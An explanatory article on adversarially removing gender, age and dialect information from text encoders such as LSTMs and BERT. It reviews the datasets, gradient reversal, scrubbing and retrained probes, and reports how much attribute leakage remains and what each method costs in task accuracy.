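# Adversarial removal of gender and age from sentence embeddings: methods, probes and the cost in task accuracy

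## What it means to remove gender or age from a sentence embedding

Software that classifies text usually has two parts. A neural network called the *encoder* turns the text into a vector of numbers, and a much smaller network, the *task head*, computes the answer from that vector. A vector that represents a whole text, such as a sentence, a tweet or a short biography, is called a *sentence embedding*. It tends to hold information the task doesn't need. For example, an embedding computed to predict someone's occupation also carries information about that person's gender, and one computed from a tweet carries information about the author's age. The aim of attribute removal is to take such information out of the embedding while keeping the task head working. In adversarial removal, the encoder is trained against another network that is trained to predict gender or age from the embedding.

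In a typical case, Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (*Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, 2024) trained BERT-Base, a widely used encoder, to identify a person's occupation from a short online biography. The biographies contained no names or gendered pronouns, and the model chose the right occupation out of 28 for 84.6% of them. The researchers then froze the model and trained new classifiers, called probes, to predict gender from the embeddings alone. The probes averaged 67.3% balanced accuracy, which weights both genders equally, so guessing would score 50%.

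Most of the vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Let *x* be a text, *y* the right answer to the task, and *z* the *protected attribute*, a trait such as gender, age or race on which the decision should not depend. The encoder *h* computes the embedding *h(x)*, and the task head *c* computes the answer *c(h(x))*. The attribute has *leaked* if someone can train a classifier that predicts *z* from *h(x)* with better than chance accuracy, and is *guarded* if nobody can. *Leakage* is the margin over chance, which is 17.3 points in the biography case.

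Requiring that no classifier can predict the attribute from the embedding better than chance is a demanding condition. If the attribute splits the texts evenly, the best accuracy any classifier could reach is ½ + ½·*D*, where *D* is the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If the best classifier scored 50%, men's and women's embeddings would have the same distribution, and any task head placed on top would give each answer at the same rate for both groups. Experimenters cannot try every classifier, so in practice "guarded" means that probes of a stated kind did no better than chance. If those probes are weak, their failure is only weak evidence that the attribute has been removed.

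### Why deleting the words is not enough

One approach is to delete explicit gender markers from the text before encoding it. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tried this on the biographies they had collected. They deleted the subject's first name and eleven words: the gendered pronouns plus "mr", "mrs" and "ms". In one of their examples, the biography of an invented nurse called Nancy Lee still mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes after the deletions. None of these details is explicitly gendered, but some are more common in women's biographies than in men's.

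To measure how much gender information was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender and drew equal numbers of men and women from each, so that a classifier could not succeed by identifying the occupation and guessing its usual gender. A simple classifier that used only the presence or absence of each word still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. The network put the most weight on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". De-Arteaga and colleagues judged it infeasible to delete every word that correlates with gender because there are so many.

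The leftover signal affects decisions. With all words present, their word-presence classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. Deleting the gendered words narrowed such gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but did not close them. Across occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. With the pronouns gone, the recurrent network also put more weight on the word "women", which served as a substitute.

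### Two aims of removal

Elazar and Goldberg begin with decisions about credit, insurance and hiring. If the embedding contains no information about gender, nothing computed from it can depend on gender. They call this fairness by blindness, which is one of several definitions of fairness.

The other aim is privacy. An organisation may store or share embeddings in place of the original texts, and whoever receives them can train a classifier to recover the writers' traits. Li, Baldwin and Cohn had used adversarial training for this purpose earlier in 2018.

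Fairness and privacy set different standards for removal. A hiring decision depends only on what the task head uses from the embedding, so a trace of gender that the head doesn't use harms no applicant. Even a trace that it uses may not produce unequal results. De-Arteaga and colleagues found occupations with little or no gap between the genders where the network still gave weight to the word "women". For privacy, any recoverable trace is a loss, because the attacker chooses the classifier. Much of the research on removal is motivated by fairness but measures success with probes, which apply the privacy standard. That test is stricter than necessary for decisions that don't use gender, and it doesn't show whether the decisions became more equal.

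### Four datasets and their labels

Most of the experiments use the same four collections of English text. Their labels differ a good deal in quality.

De-Arteaga and colleagues built BIOS by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title. They obtained 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The task label is the job title in the opening sentence, and the encoder receives only the text after that sentence. The gender label comes from pronouns, so it is binary and leaves out anyone whom "he" or "she" does not describe. It records the gender of the biography's subject, who may not have written the text. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly larger copy of about 430,000 biographies.

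PAN16 is a collection of tweets labelled with the gender and age of the people who wrote them. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016) built it for a contest in inferring these traits from writing, which they describe in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*. Removal studies use it for the opposite purpose, with an artificial task in which they strip out every mention of another user and have the encoder predict whether the tweet had contained one. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues count 428 English-language authors, while Elazar and Goldberg count 436, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Annotators found the authors through public LinkedIn profiles. They took age from a birth date or, more often, estimated it from the year a degree began, and they judged gender from the name and photograph. PAN, the series of contests, supplies only links to the tweets, so each research group has to download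 its own copy.

Age scores on PAN16 need careful interpretation, partly because studies group ages differently. Elazar and Goldberg used two groups, 18–34 and 35 or over, so chance is 50%. The later studies use five, so chance is 20%. Only 26 of the English authors are in the youngest of the five groups, and only six are 65 or older. Balanced accuracy, the usual score for probes, averages the groups' accuracies, so those six people determine a fifth of the score. Hauzenberger and colleagues split their 200,000 tweets at random, so the same authors presumably appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could then score well by recognising individuals, without learning how older people write in general.

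For the FDCL18 dataset, described in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers label 80,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Because abuse is rare in a random sample, they added tweets that combined strongly negative sentiment with an offensive word. Five workers judged each tweet, and at least four agreed on 55.9% of them. Nearly half the workers came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States, which matters for judgments about American slang. A fuller version has 99,996 tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech detectors, reports that 5.0% of these are hateful and 27.2% abusive. Founta and colleagues did not record the dialect of the people who wrote the tweets. Later researchers labelled dialect with a statistical model and kept the tweets, about 62,000,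 that it gave a probability above 0.5 of being African American or White American English.

That model comes from the work behind DIAL, the last of the four. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, gathered 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users had sent from known places in the United States in 2013. They looked up the census area of each tweet, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial make-up of these areas for each user *u* to get a vector π_u of white, black, Hispanic and Asian shares. The model treats each message as a mixture of four vocabularies, one for each group, and draws the proportions of the mixture from a Dirichlet distribution centred on π_u. A tweet's wording can shift these proportions away from π_u, so the model can classify a tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood as something other than African-American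 English.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against 31 spellings that earlier research had tied to African-American English, and 30 of them were at least as probable in the vocabulary for black neighbourhoods as in the others. They regard the census figures as only a rough proxy for an author's race. Many African Americans do not speak the dialect, and some of its speakers are not African American. Elazar and Goldberg nonetheless used dialect as a stand-in for race. They kept tweets that the model labelled with more than 80% confidence, and drew 166,000 for training and 10,000 for development. Because the label depends partly on the words, they call it an extreme case in which the language is very predictive of the attribute. The labelling in FDCL18 is even more circular, because the label is the model's prediction for the same tweet that the encoder receives. A probe that recovers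 this label has learned to reproduce another classifier's predictions, which may tell us little about whether it could identify a person's race.

### The encoders, and what leaks before any removal

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was a one-layer LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text word by word and updates a vector at each step. The final vector is the embedding. The later studies use transformers, which process all the words together through a stack of layers and were pretrained on large amounts of general text. BERT-Base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 109 million parameters. RoBERTa-Base has the same number of layers and vector size, but a larger vocabulary, longer pretraining and about 125 million parameters. BERT-Mini has 4 layers, vectors of 256 numbers and 11 million parameters.

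In 2018 Elazar and Goldberg first trained an LSTM to predict the protected attributes directly, to measure how much information about them the tweets contained. Its accuracy was 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age. They then trained encoders on the main tasks, without trying to remove either attribute, and trained probes to predict the attributes from the resulting embeddings. The data had equal numbers in every class, so chance accuracy was 50% and distinguishing men from women did not help the encoder with the task.

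| Encoder's task | Attribute | Trained directly on the attribute | Probe, balanced data | Probe, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions (PAN16) | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mentions (PAN16) | Age, two groups | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Mentions (DIAL) | Race, by dialect | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Sentiment (DIAL) | Race, by dialect | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |

An encoder that had learned only to detect mentions thus kept more than half of the margin over chance that direct training achieved, for both gender and age. The last column comes from encoders trained on data in which the task and the attribute are correlated, as when 80% of the tweets in one class come from men and 80% in the other from women. Leakage rose in every row, by 9 points for sentiment and race but by only 0.3 for age. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested these probes on balanced data, because otherwise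 a probe could have predicted race from sentiment, and its score would have overstated what the encoder had stored about race itself.

These encoders are small and were trained on modest amounts of data, but more training does not remove the problem. Elazar and Goldberg ran the same test on DeepMoji, an existing encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a sentence. Probes on its embeddings predicted race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%. These accuracies are about as high as those of the LSTM trained directly on those attributes, and higher for age.

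Masoudian and colleagues give the corresponding figures for the transformers, after ordinary training on the task and before any removal. All are balanced accuracies.

| Dataset and attribute | Chance | BERT-Mini | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS, gender | 50% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| PAN16, gender | 50% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 63.6% |
| PAN16, age in five groups | 20% | 40.9% | 42.3% | 22.7% |
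| FDCL18, dialect | 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% |

Encoder size makes little difference to how well probes recover gender on BIOS or dialect. Oddly, probes for age on RoBERTa-Base score close to chance even before any removal. When the researchers froze the encoder's parameters and trained only small added layers on the same task, the probes scored 31.9%. Full training may have overwritten what the encoder held about age, or the probes may have missed it. The BERT-Base figure for age is also uncertain, because Hauzenberger and colleagues report 53.6% for the same encoder, task and age groups. They took the best of five probes, while Masoudian and colleagues averaged five, which probably explains part of the difference. This 11-point gap before removal is as large as some of the improvements reported for removal methods, so a method's score is best compared with a baseline from the same study.

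## Training an encoder against an adversary

The adversary is a small classifier that receives the embedding *h(x)*, predicts the protected attribute *z*, and trains alongside the encoder. Cross-entropy measures its errors and those of the task head. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a classifier gave to the right answer. Write *L*_task for the task head's cross-entropy and *L*_adv for that of the adversary *a*. Training then looks for

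min over *h*, *c* and max over *a* of *L*_task(*c(h(x))*, *y*) − λ · *L*_adv(*a(h(x))*, *z*).

The adversary raises this quantity by reducing its own loss, while the encoder lowers it by reducing the task loss and increasing the adversary's loss. The removal weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the task. A solution is a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the adversary can improve its objective while the other stays fixed.

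The technique comes from image recognition. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a classifier trained on one source of images, such as synthetic ones, to work on another. Their adversary therefore predicted which source an image came from. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, applied the same objective to traits such as gender and extended it to several traits by using one adversary for each.

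### One training step

Standard training software only minimises, so it can't search for a saddle point directly. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer has no learned parameters. It leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into embeddings, and the task head and the adversary each compute their predictions.
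2. The program compares the predictions with the true labels to get *L*_task and *L*_adv.
3. Backpropagation computes the gradients, which give the rate at which each loss would change if a parameter rose slightly. The adversary's parameters receive the ordinary gradient of *L*_adv. The reversal layer multiplies that gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder, where it is added to the task gradient.
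4. Every parameter moves a small step against the gradient it has received.

With a learning rate μ, the three updates are

θ_c ← θ_c − μ · ∂*L*_task/∂θ_c
θ_a ← θ_a − μ · ∂*L*_adv/∂θ_a
θ_h ← θ_h − μ · (∂*L*_task/∂θ_h − λ · ∂*L*_adv/∂θ_h).

Only the encoder's update contains λ, so the adversary learns at full speed whatever the removal weight.

Suppose training could move a single coordinate of one embedding directly, and that the coordinate's gradient is 0.5 for the task loss and 0.3 for the adversary's loss. Raising the coordinate would raise both losses, so training on the task alone would lower it. The reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient, so with λ = 1 the encoder receives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The coordinate still falls, but at 40% of the speed it would under the task alone.

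| λ | Task gradient | Reversed gradient | Sum | Movement at learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.10 |

When λ exceeds 5/3, the coordinate moves in the direction that harms the task. At λ = 5, it moves twice as far as it would under task training alone, and in the opposite direction. A large λ often ruins the task, as the experiments below show, but it doesn't have to, because a real embedding has hundreds of coordinates and the two gradients agree at some of them.

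Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", because it diverges quickly under the wrong settings. One remedy is to introduce the adversary gradually. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019), a study of answering questions about images, keeps λ at 0 for an initial period and then raises it linearly to its final value, so that the encoder receives only task gradients at first.

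### Why defeating one adversary proves little

An adversary that scores 50% may have nothing left to find, or it may just be looking in the wrong place. Information theory makes the difference precise. Let *A* be the attribute (the *z* of the formulas above) and *Z* the embedding. The mutual information between them is

*I(Z;A)* = *H(A)* − *H(A|Z)*,

where *H(A)* is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the embedding, and *H(A|Z)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For gender in a balanced dataset, *H(A)* is 1 bit. An adversary's cross-entropy equals *H(A|Z)* plus a penalty for the distance between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

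*I(Z;A)* ≥ *H(A)* − (the adversary's cross-entropy).

The information an embedding carries about the attribute *A* is at least *H(A)* minus the adversary's cross-entropy. *H(A)* depends only on the data, so when the encoder raises the cross-entropy, it lowers this bound but does not necessarily reduce the information itself.

An extreme case is an embedding with one coordinate, which is +1 for women and −1 for men. The adversary has learned to give 90% probability to "woman" when the coordinate is positive and to "man" when it is negative. Its cross-entropy is 0.15 bits, so the lower bound on the information is 0.85 bits. If the encoder then swaps the signs, the adversary gives the right answer only 10% probability, its cross-entropy rises to 3.32 bits, and the bound falls to −2.32 bits, which is no constraint because information is never negative. The embedding still holds the full bit,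 and a new classifier would predict gender perfectly.

The two sides are equal only when the adversary is optimal. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive the adversarial loss from the same identity and attribute part of its failures to suboptimal adversaries. They suggest that training the adversary for longer than usual might help. Ganin and Lempitsky had similarly stated that, in their method, the adversary's loss measures how far apart two groups of embeddings are only if the adversary is optimal. The adversary is seldom optimal during training because the encoder changes at every step.

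Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, raise the further problem that cross-entropy has no upper limit. With a large enough λ, the encoder can always gain more by making the adversary's errors worse than by doing the task. On the DIAL tweets, with race as the attribute, their adversarially trained classifier broke down once λ exceeded 5. In a text-generation task with five categories of restaurant review, the breakdown began at λ = 0.01. Generation is a different kind of task, but removing age in five groups may run into the same problem.

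### Elazar and Goldberg's test

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 how large the gap between an adversary and a new classifier can be. Their encoder was the one-layer LSTM described above, with 300 units, and the task head and the adversary each had one hidden layer of the same size. They trained all three together for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with λ = 1, on data in which every combination of task label and attribute was equally common.

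The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, which suggested that the encoder had removed the protected attribute. The encoder was then frozen, and a probe with the same architecture as the adversary was trained on the same tweets. With sentiment as the task and race as the protected attribute, the adversary's accuracy after 50 epochs was 49.0%, while the probe's was 56.0%. On tweets the encoder had never seen, the probe reached 59.7%.

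| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, before | Task accuracy, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age (two groups) | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Chance accuracy is 50% throughout. Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage from the sentiment encoder, but only about a sixth of the gender leakage and a fifth of the age leakage. For gender and age, task accuracy fell by about as many points as probe accuracy. The best result was for race in the mention task, where leakage fell by 8.4 points with no loss of task accuracy, though the probe still scored 13 points above chance.

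### Larger adversaries, larger λ and several adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg next tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. They enlarged the adversary's hidden layer to between 500 and 8,000 units, varied λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained two, three, five or ten adversaries at once from different random starting points. They tested every variant with the same 300-unit probe. The table gives task accuracy, then leakage in points above chance.

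| Setting | Sentiment / race | Mentions / gender | Mentions / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 64.7 / 6.0 | 75.6 / 8.5 | 72.5 / 7.3 |
| 500 units | 64.1 / 6.7 | 73.8 / 8.1 | 71.4 / 4.3 |
| 8,000 units | 65.0 / 7.1 | 75.7 / 5.4 | 71.9 / 9.8 |
| λ = 1.5 | 64.9 / 7.4 | 75.6 / 4.9 | 72.5 / 6.8 |
| λ = 5 | 50.0 / – | 73.6 / 6.5 | 69.0 / 3.2 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8 / 4.8 | 74.3 / 4.1 | 70.1 / 5.7 |

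No setting was best for all three attributes. An adversary of 8,000 units helped with gender but left more age information than training without an adversary (9.8 points against 9.4). For race, no change to the adversary's size or to λ improved on the original settings. Some of this variation is probably noise, since sampling error alone is about one point either way with 10,000 development tweets, and the results do not improve steadily as the adversary grows.

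Using five adversaries gave the most consistent improvement but somewhat reduced task accuracy and stability. Task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five epochs before improving. With ten adversaries, the encoder never learned the task. Sentiment training also failed at λ = 5, with accuracy at chance (50.0%). Combining the methods brought no further gain, nor did restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it a head start, adding more layers to it, or randomly switching off parts of the embedding during training.

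They repeated the trials for sentiment and race on the skewed data. Without an adversary, leakage was 23.5 points and task accuracy was 79.5%. One adversary reduced leakage to 10.6 points and accuracy to 76.8%. Larger adversaries, other values of λ, and ensembles of two or three adversaries all left more leakage. An ensemble of five reduced leakage to 8.6 points, but accuracy fell to 71.5%.

### Where the remaining information was

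Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the probe succeeded on other tweets because the encoder had overfitted, removing the attributes only from its training tweets. They trained probes on 90% of the encoded training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Overfitting should have produced scores near 50%, but the probes scored 62.2% for race in the sentiment task, 64.3% for race in the mention task, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age. The adversary had therefore missed information even in the tweets it was trained on, as one would expect from the bound when an adversary is not optimal.

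Swapping the word vectors between two trained sentiment encoders, one leaky and one trained against five adversaries, showed that most of the leakage came from the LSTM that combines the vectors. Probe accuracy was 59.3% for the adversarially trained LSTM with leaky word vectors. It was 67.8% for the leaky LSTM with adversarially trained word vectors, higher than the 64.5% for the original leaky encoder.

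The word vectors still contributed, and Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words were the reason. A word that appears only a few times gets few updates during training, so its vector may keep whatever it reveals about race. They trained the encoder ten times from different starting points, with a new probe each time, and selected the tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. These contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". Words found only in such tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words found only in tweets on which the probes split evenly. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because unusual spellings are often both rare and strongly tied to a dialect, so they could reveal the author's race however many updates they received.

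### Adversaries that differ from one another

Adversaries that differ only in their random starting points may learn to use the same clues. To discourage this, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*. Each adversary *i* computes a hidden representation *h_i* of the embedding, and the penalty is the sum of ‖*h_i*ᵀ*h_j*‖² over all pairs of different adversaries. The penalty is zero when the representations are orthogonal, so minimizing it pushes each adversary to use information that the others ignore. The adversaries can also reduce it by making their representations small. Too heavy a penalty made the adversaries underfit, which lowered task accuracy and made the decisions less equal between groups.

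Han and colleagues kept the DeepMoji encoder fixed and trained two layers on top of it to predict sentiment in the DIAL tweets. The training data had the same 80–20 skew as Elazar and Goldberg's, and the test data were balanced. They trained linear probes and also measured how unequal the classifier's decisions were, using two gaps between the dialect groups. The true-positive gap is the difference in the share of positive examples that the classifier recognises, and the true-negative gap is the same difference for negative examples. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

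| Training | Task accuracy | True-positive gap | True-negative gap | Probe on hidden layer | Probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three, independent | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three, pushed apart | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

The penalty made the decisions more equal and the training steadier. The standard deviation of the true-positive gap across runs fell from 3.5 points with independent adversaries to 1.8 with the penalty. Task accuracy rose in all three adversarial settings, probably because a classifier that relied on dialect during training made more mistakes on the balanced test data. Using more than three adversaries brought little further improvement.

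The hidden layer still leaked almost as much as before, and a linear probe was enough to detect it. Han and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tried gives meaningful privacy. They partly blame the fixed encoder, and recommend training the whole encoder against the adversary. The fixed encoder may not be the full explanation, since the two trainable layers could in principle have discarded the dialect. The adversaries' learning rate was also a tenth of the main model's, so they may have lagged behind it. The result is more encouraging for fairness than the probe scores suggest, because the gaps between the groups narrowed a good deal even though the embedding still leaked. *EMO-Debias* (2025), a comparison of methods for recognising emotion in speech, reuses the design with three adversaries.

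### Adversarial Scrubbing

Diversity does not prevent the sign-swapping trick, in which the encoder makes the adversary wrong without removing any information. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, changed the encoder's training objective. They put a two-layer network called the scrubber after BERT-Base and trained both to raise the *entropy* of the adversary's output, which is highest when the adversary gives every class the same probability. A confidently wrong adversary has low entropy, so the objective does not reward sign-swapping. The method uses no reversal layer, and in each round the adversary trains first, then the encoder, scrubber and task head train together.

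Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also tried a second penalty, the δ-loss, on the probability that the adversary gives to the correct class. With two classes, the scrubber learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and probes could still recover the attribute. They therefore used the δ-loss only on a dialogue dataset with three gender labels. On that dataset, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 49.5 with the δ-loss alone and 29.8 with both penalties, compared with 33.3 for chance.

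On the tweets, scrubbing removed gender much better than any method Elazar and Goldberg had tried. Leakage is again measured in points above chance, and age is split into two groups.

| Attribute | Task accuracy, BERT before and after | Leakage, BERT before and after | Leakage, LSTM with five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (sentiment) | 76.4%, 72.9% | 31.2, 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Gender (mentions) | 89.7%, 89.8% | 18.5, 0.8 | 4.1 |
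| Age (mentions) | 89.3%, 89.2% | 10.1, 4.7 | 5.7 |

BERT leaked more information than the LSTM before adversarial training, especially about race. The training removed more information about race from BERT than from the LSTM, but also left more behind. Removing gender and age barely reduced performance on the mention task. For age, the probe's F1 score of 50.5 looks like chance, but its accuracy was still 4.7 points above chance, so whether age appears protected depends on the metric.

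These scores apply only to the scrubber's output. From the vector that BERT passes to the scrubber, classifiers could still predict race with an F1 score of 69.7, and gender and age with scores of about 62. Storing that vector would do little to protect privacy.

The results also varied more than the table shows. In a separate experiment on the 120,000 training tweets that had both gender and age labels, scrubbing gender alone lowered the probe's gender F1 from 69.3 to only 64.2, compared with a drop from 68.6 to 48.6 in the main experiment. Scrubbing both attributes at once, with one adversary for each, worked better. The probe then scored 54.4 for gender and 53.8 for age, and task performance did not drop.

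The biography results need more caution. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report an F1 of 99.9 for predicting occupation, while Masoudian and colleagues' BERT-Base chose the right occupation for 84.6% of biographies. Probes on BERT before fine-tuning predicted gender with an F1 of 99.2. Scores this high suggest that the texts still included job titles and gendered words. If so, the fall in gender F1 from 62.3 to 57.1 is weak evidence of how well the method removes gender from cleaned biographies.

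They also prove that scrubbing converges without leaking the attribute, but the proof assumes an adversary that predicts the attribute as well as possible. The information bound becomes exact under the same condition, which training does not guarantee.

### Adversarial training against deleting words

Researchers have recently tested whether an adversary is worth adding when one can edit the text instead. They use FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs that combine biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection with invented qualifications. Each CV has an unbiased score and one that favours men, so they can train on the biased scores and check the results against the unbiased ones.

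In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) compared two methods with BERT and RoBERTa. One trained an adversary on the layers that merge the biography with the qualifications. The other repeatedly identified words that influenced the score and either had no clear link to the job or had a link to gender, then deleted them and retrained. They report that their approach kept the trained systems from reproducing the bias in the scores.

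Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, extended the comparison to nine encoders, from simple averages of word vectors to two commercial models from OpenAI. They tested the original biographies and versions with names, pronouns and titles removed. A classifier trained to predict gender scored between 96.9% and 99.5% on the originals and between 74.5% and 80.2% after the deletions. In both cases, it scored highest on embeddings from the largest OpenAI model.

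They kept the encoders fixed and trained the layers above them to predict the biased scores, with and without gradient reversal. For each of a range of values of α, they chose the settings that minimised the prediction error plus α times the difference between the score distributions of men and women. This gave one candidate model per α. They kept the candidates on the *Pareto front*, those for which no other candidate was better on one measure without being worse on the other. They then discarded any whose error was too far above that of the model chosen with α = 0, and took the remaining one with the smallest difference between men and women. The error is measured against biased scores, so a somewhat higher error can be a good sign.

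The table averages their results over the nine encoders. The gender ratio is the number of candidates of the less common gender in the model's top 100, divided by the number of the more common gender. Recall is the share of the truly best 100 candidates that the model placed in its top 100, averaged over men and women. The recall gap is the difference between men's and women's recall.

| Biographies | Adversary | Gender ratio in top 100 | Average recall | Recall gap |
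|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Original | Yes | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Gendered words deleted | No | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Gendered words deleted | Yes | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

On the original biographies, the adversary improved the gender ratio and the recall gap for every encoder. Deleting the words improved them more, even though Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys had allowed a 30% increase in error on the originals and only 10% on the edited texts. After deletion, adding the adversary raised average recall but had no consistent effect on fairness. The recall gap widened from 0.13 to 0.25 with RoBERTa but narrowed from 0.21 to 0.13 with MiniLM, the smaller of two sentence encoders. A single candidate changes a gender's recall by about 0.02, so small differences between encoders mean little.

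They recommend using adversarial training in addition to deleting words, not instead of it. The experiment supports this for explicit markers of gender in synthetic CVs. It doesn't show how much gender information the adversary removed, because they trained no new gender classifier on the adversarially trained layers. It also doesn't show whether adversaries are better than other ways of changing the embedding. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which uses no adversary, reports gender probes within about three points of the majority-class baseline on biographies, with occupation accuracy between 73% and 75%.

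## Measuring what is left with retrained probes

The adversary's accuracy during training is a poor measure of how much gender and age information an embedding still contains, so researchers test the finished embeddings with probes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the encoder, so that it can't adapt to the new classifier as it did to the adversary.
2. Run every text through the encoder and store its embedding together with the protected attribute.
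3. Train a probe to predict the attribute from the embedding. The probe receives neither the text nor the encoder's parameters.
4. Score the probe on embeddings of texts that were not in its training data.

Hauzenberger and colleagues use a typical probe, a two-layer network with a tanh activation between the layers. They train five such probes for up to 40 epochs each, stopping early if the validation loss has not improved for five epochs.

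### Balanced accuracy and chance

Suppose the test texts fall into *K* groups, such as genders or age ranges. Group *k* contains *n_k* texts, and the probe classifies *c_k* of them correctly. Then

balanced accuracy = (1/*K*) · Σ_k *c_k* / *n_k*.

If 80 of 100 texts are by men and 20 are by women, a probe that always predicts "man" has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of only (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. A second probe that correctly classifies 60 of the men's texts and 12 of the women's has a lower accuracy, 72%, but a higher balanced accuracy, (75% + 60%)/2 = 67.5%. Balanced accuracy ranks the two correctly, because only the second probe has extracted gender information from the embeddings.

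Chance-level balanced accuracy is 1/*K* for *K* groups, however unequal their sizes. If the embeddings are independent of the attribute, a probe predicts *k* at the same rate for every group, so the share of group *k* it classifies correctly equals the share of all texts for which it predicts *k*. These shares add up to 1 across the groups, so their average is 1/*K*, or 50% for two genders and 20% for five age groups.

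A probe score clearly below chance also shows that the embedding depends on the attribute, since a probe given no information about the attribute would score 1/*K* apart from sampling error. With two groups, swapping the answers of a probe that scores 40% gives one that scores 60%. Elazar and Goldberg therefore treat scores below 50% as just as informative as those above, and one of their gender probes scored 7.2 points below 50%. Because a probe is trained to predict correctly, such a result probably means that the association it learned is reversed in the held-out texts.

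A score at chance is harder to interpret, especially when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose 2% of tweets come from people of 65 or over, and some feature of the embedding raises that probability to 10%. A younger group is still the better guess, so the probe's answers and score don't change. This could affect the age results on PAN16, because Hauzenberger and colleagues and Masoudian and colleagues both left its age groups at their natural sizes. In the BIOS and FDCL18 training data, they evened out the groups by repeating texts from the smaller one.

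### Same encoder, same tweets, different scores

Before any removal, these two studies' age scores for BERT-Base on PAN16 differ by 11 points. The gap is hard to explain because both studies come from the same research group, use the same task and age ranges, and report nearly the same gender scores.

| | Hauzenberger and colleagues | Masoudian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | Best of five probes | Mean of five probes |
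| Probe training | Up to 40 epochs, early stopping | 30 epochs |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random during training) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
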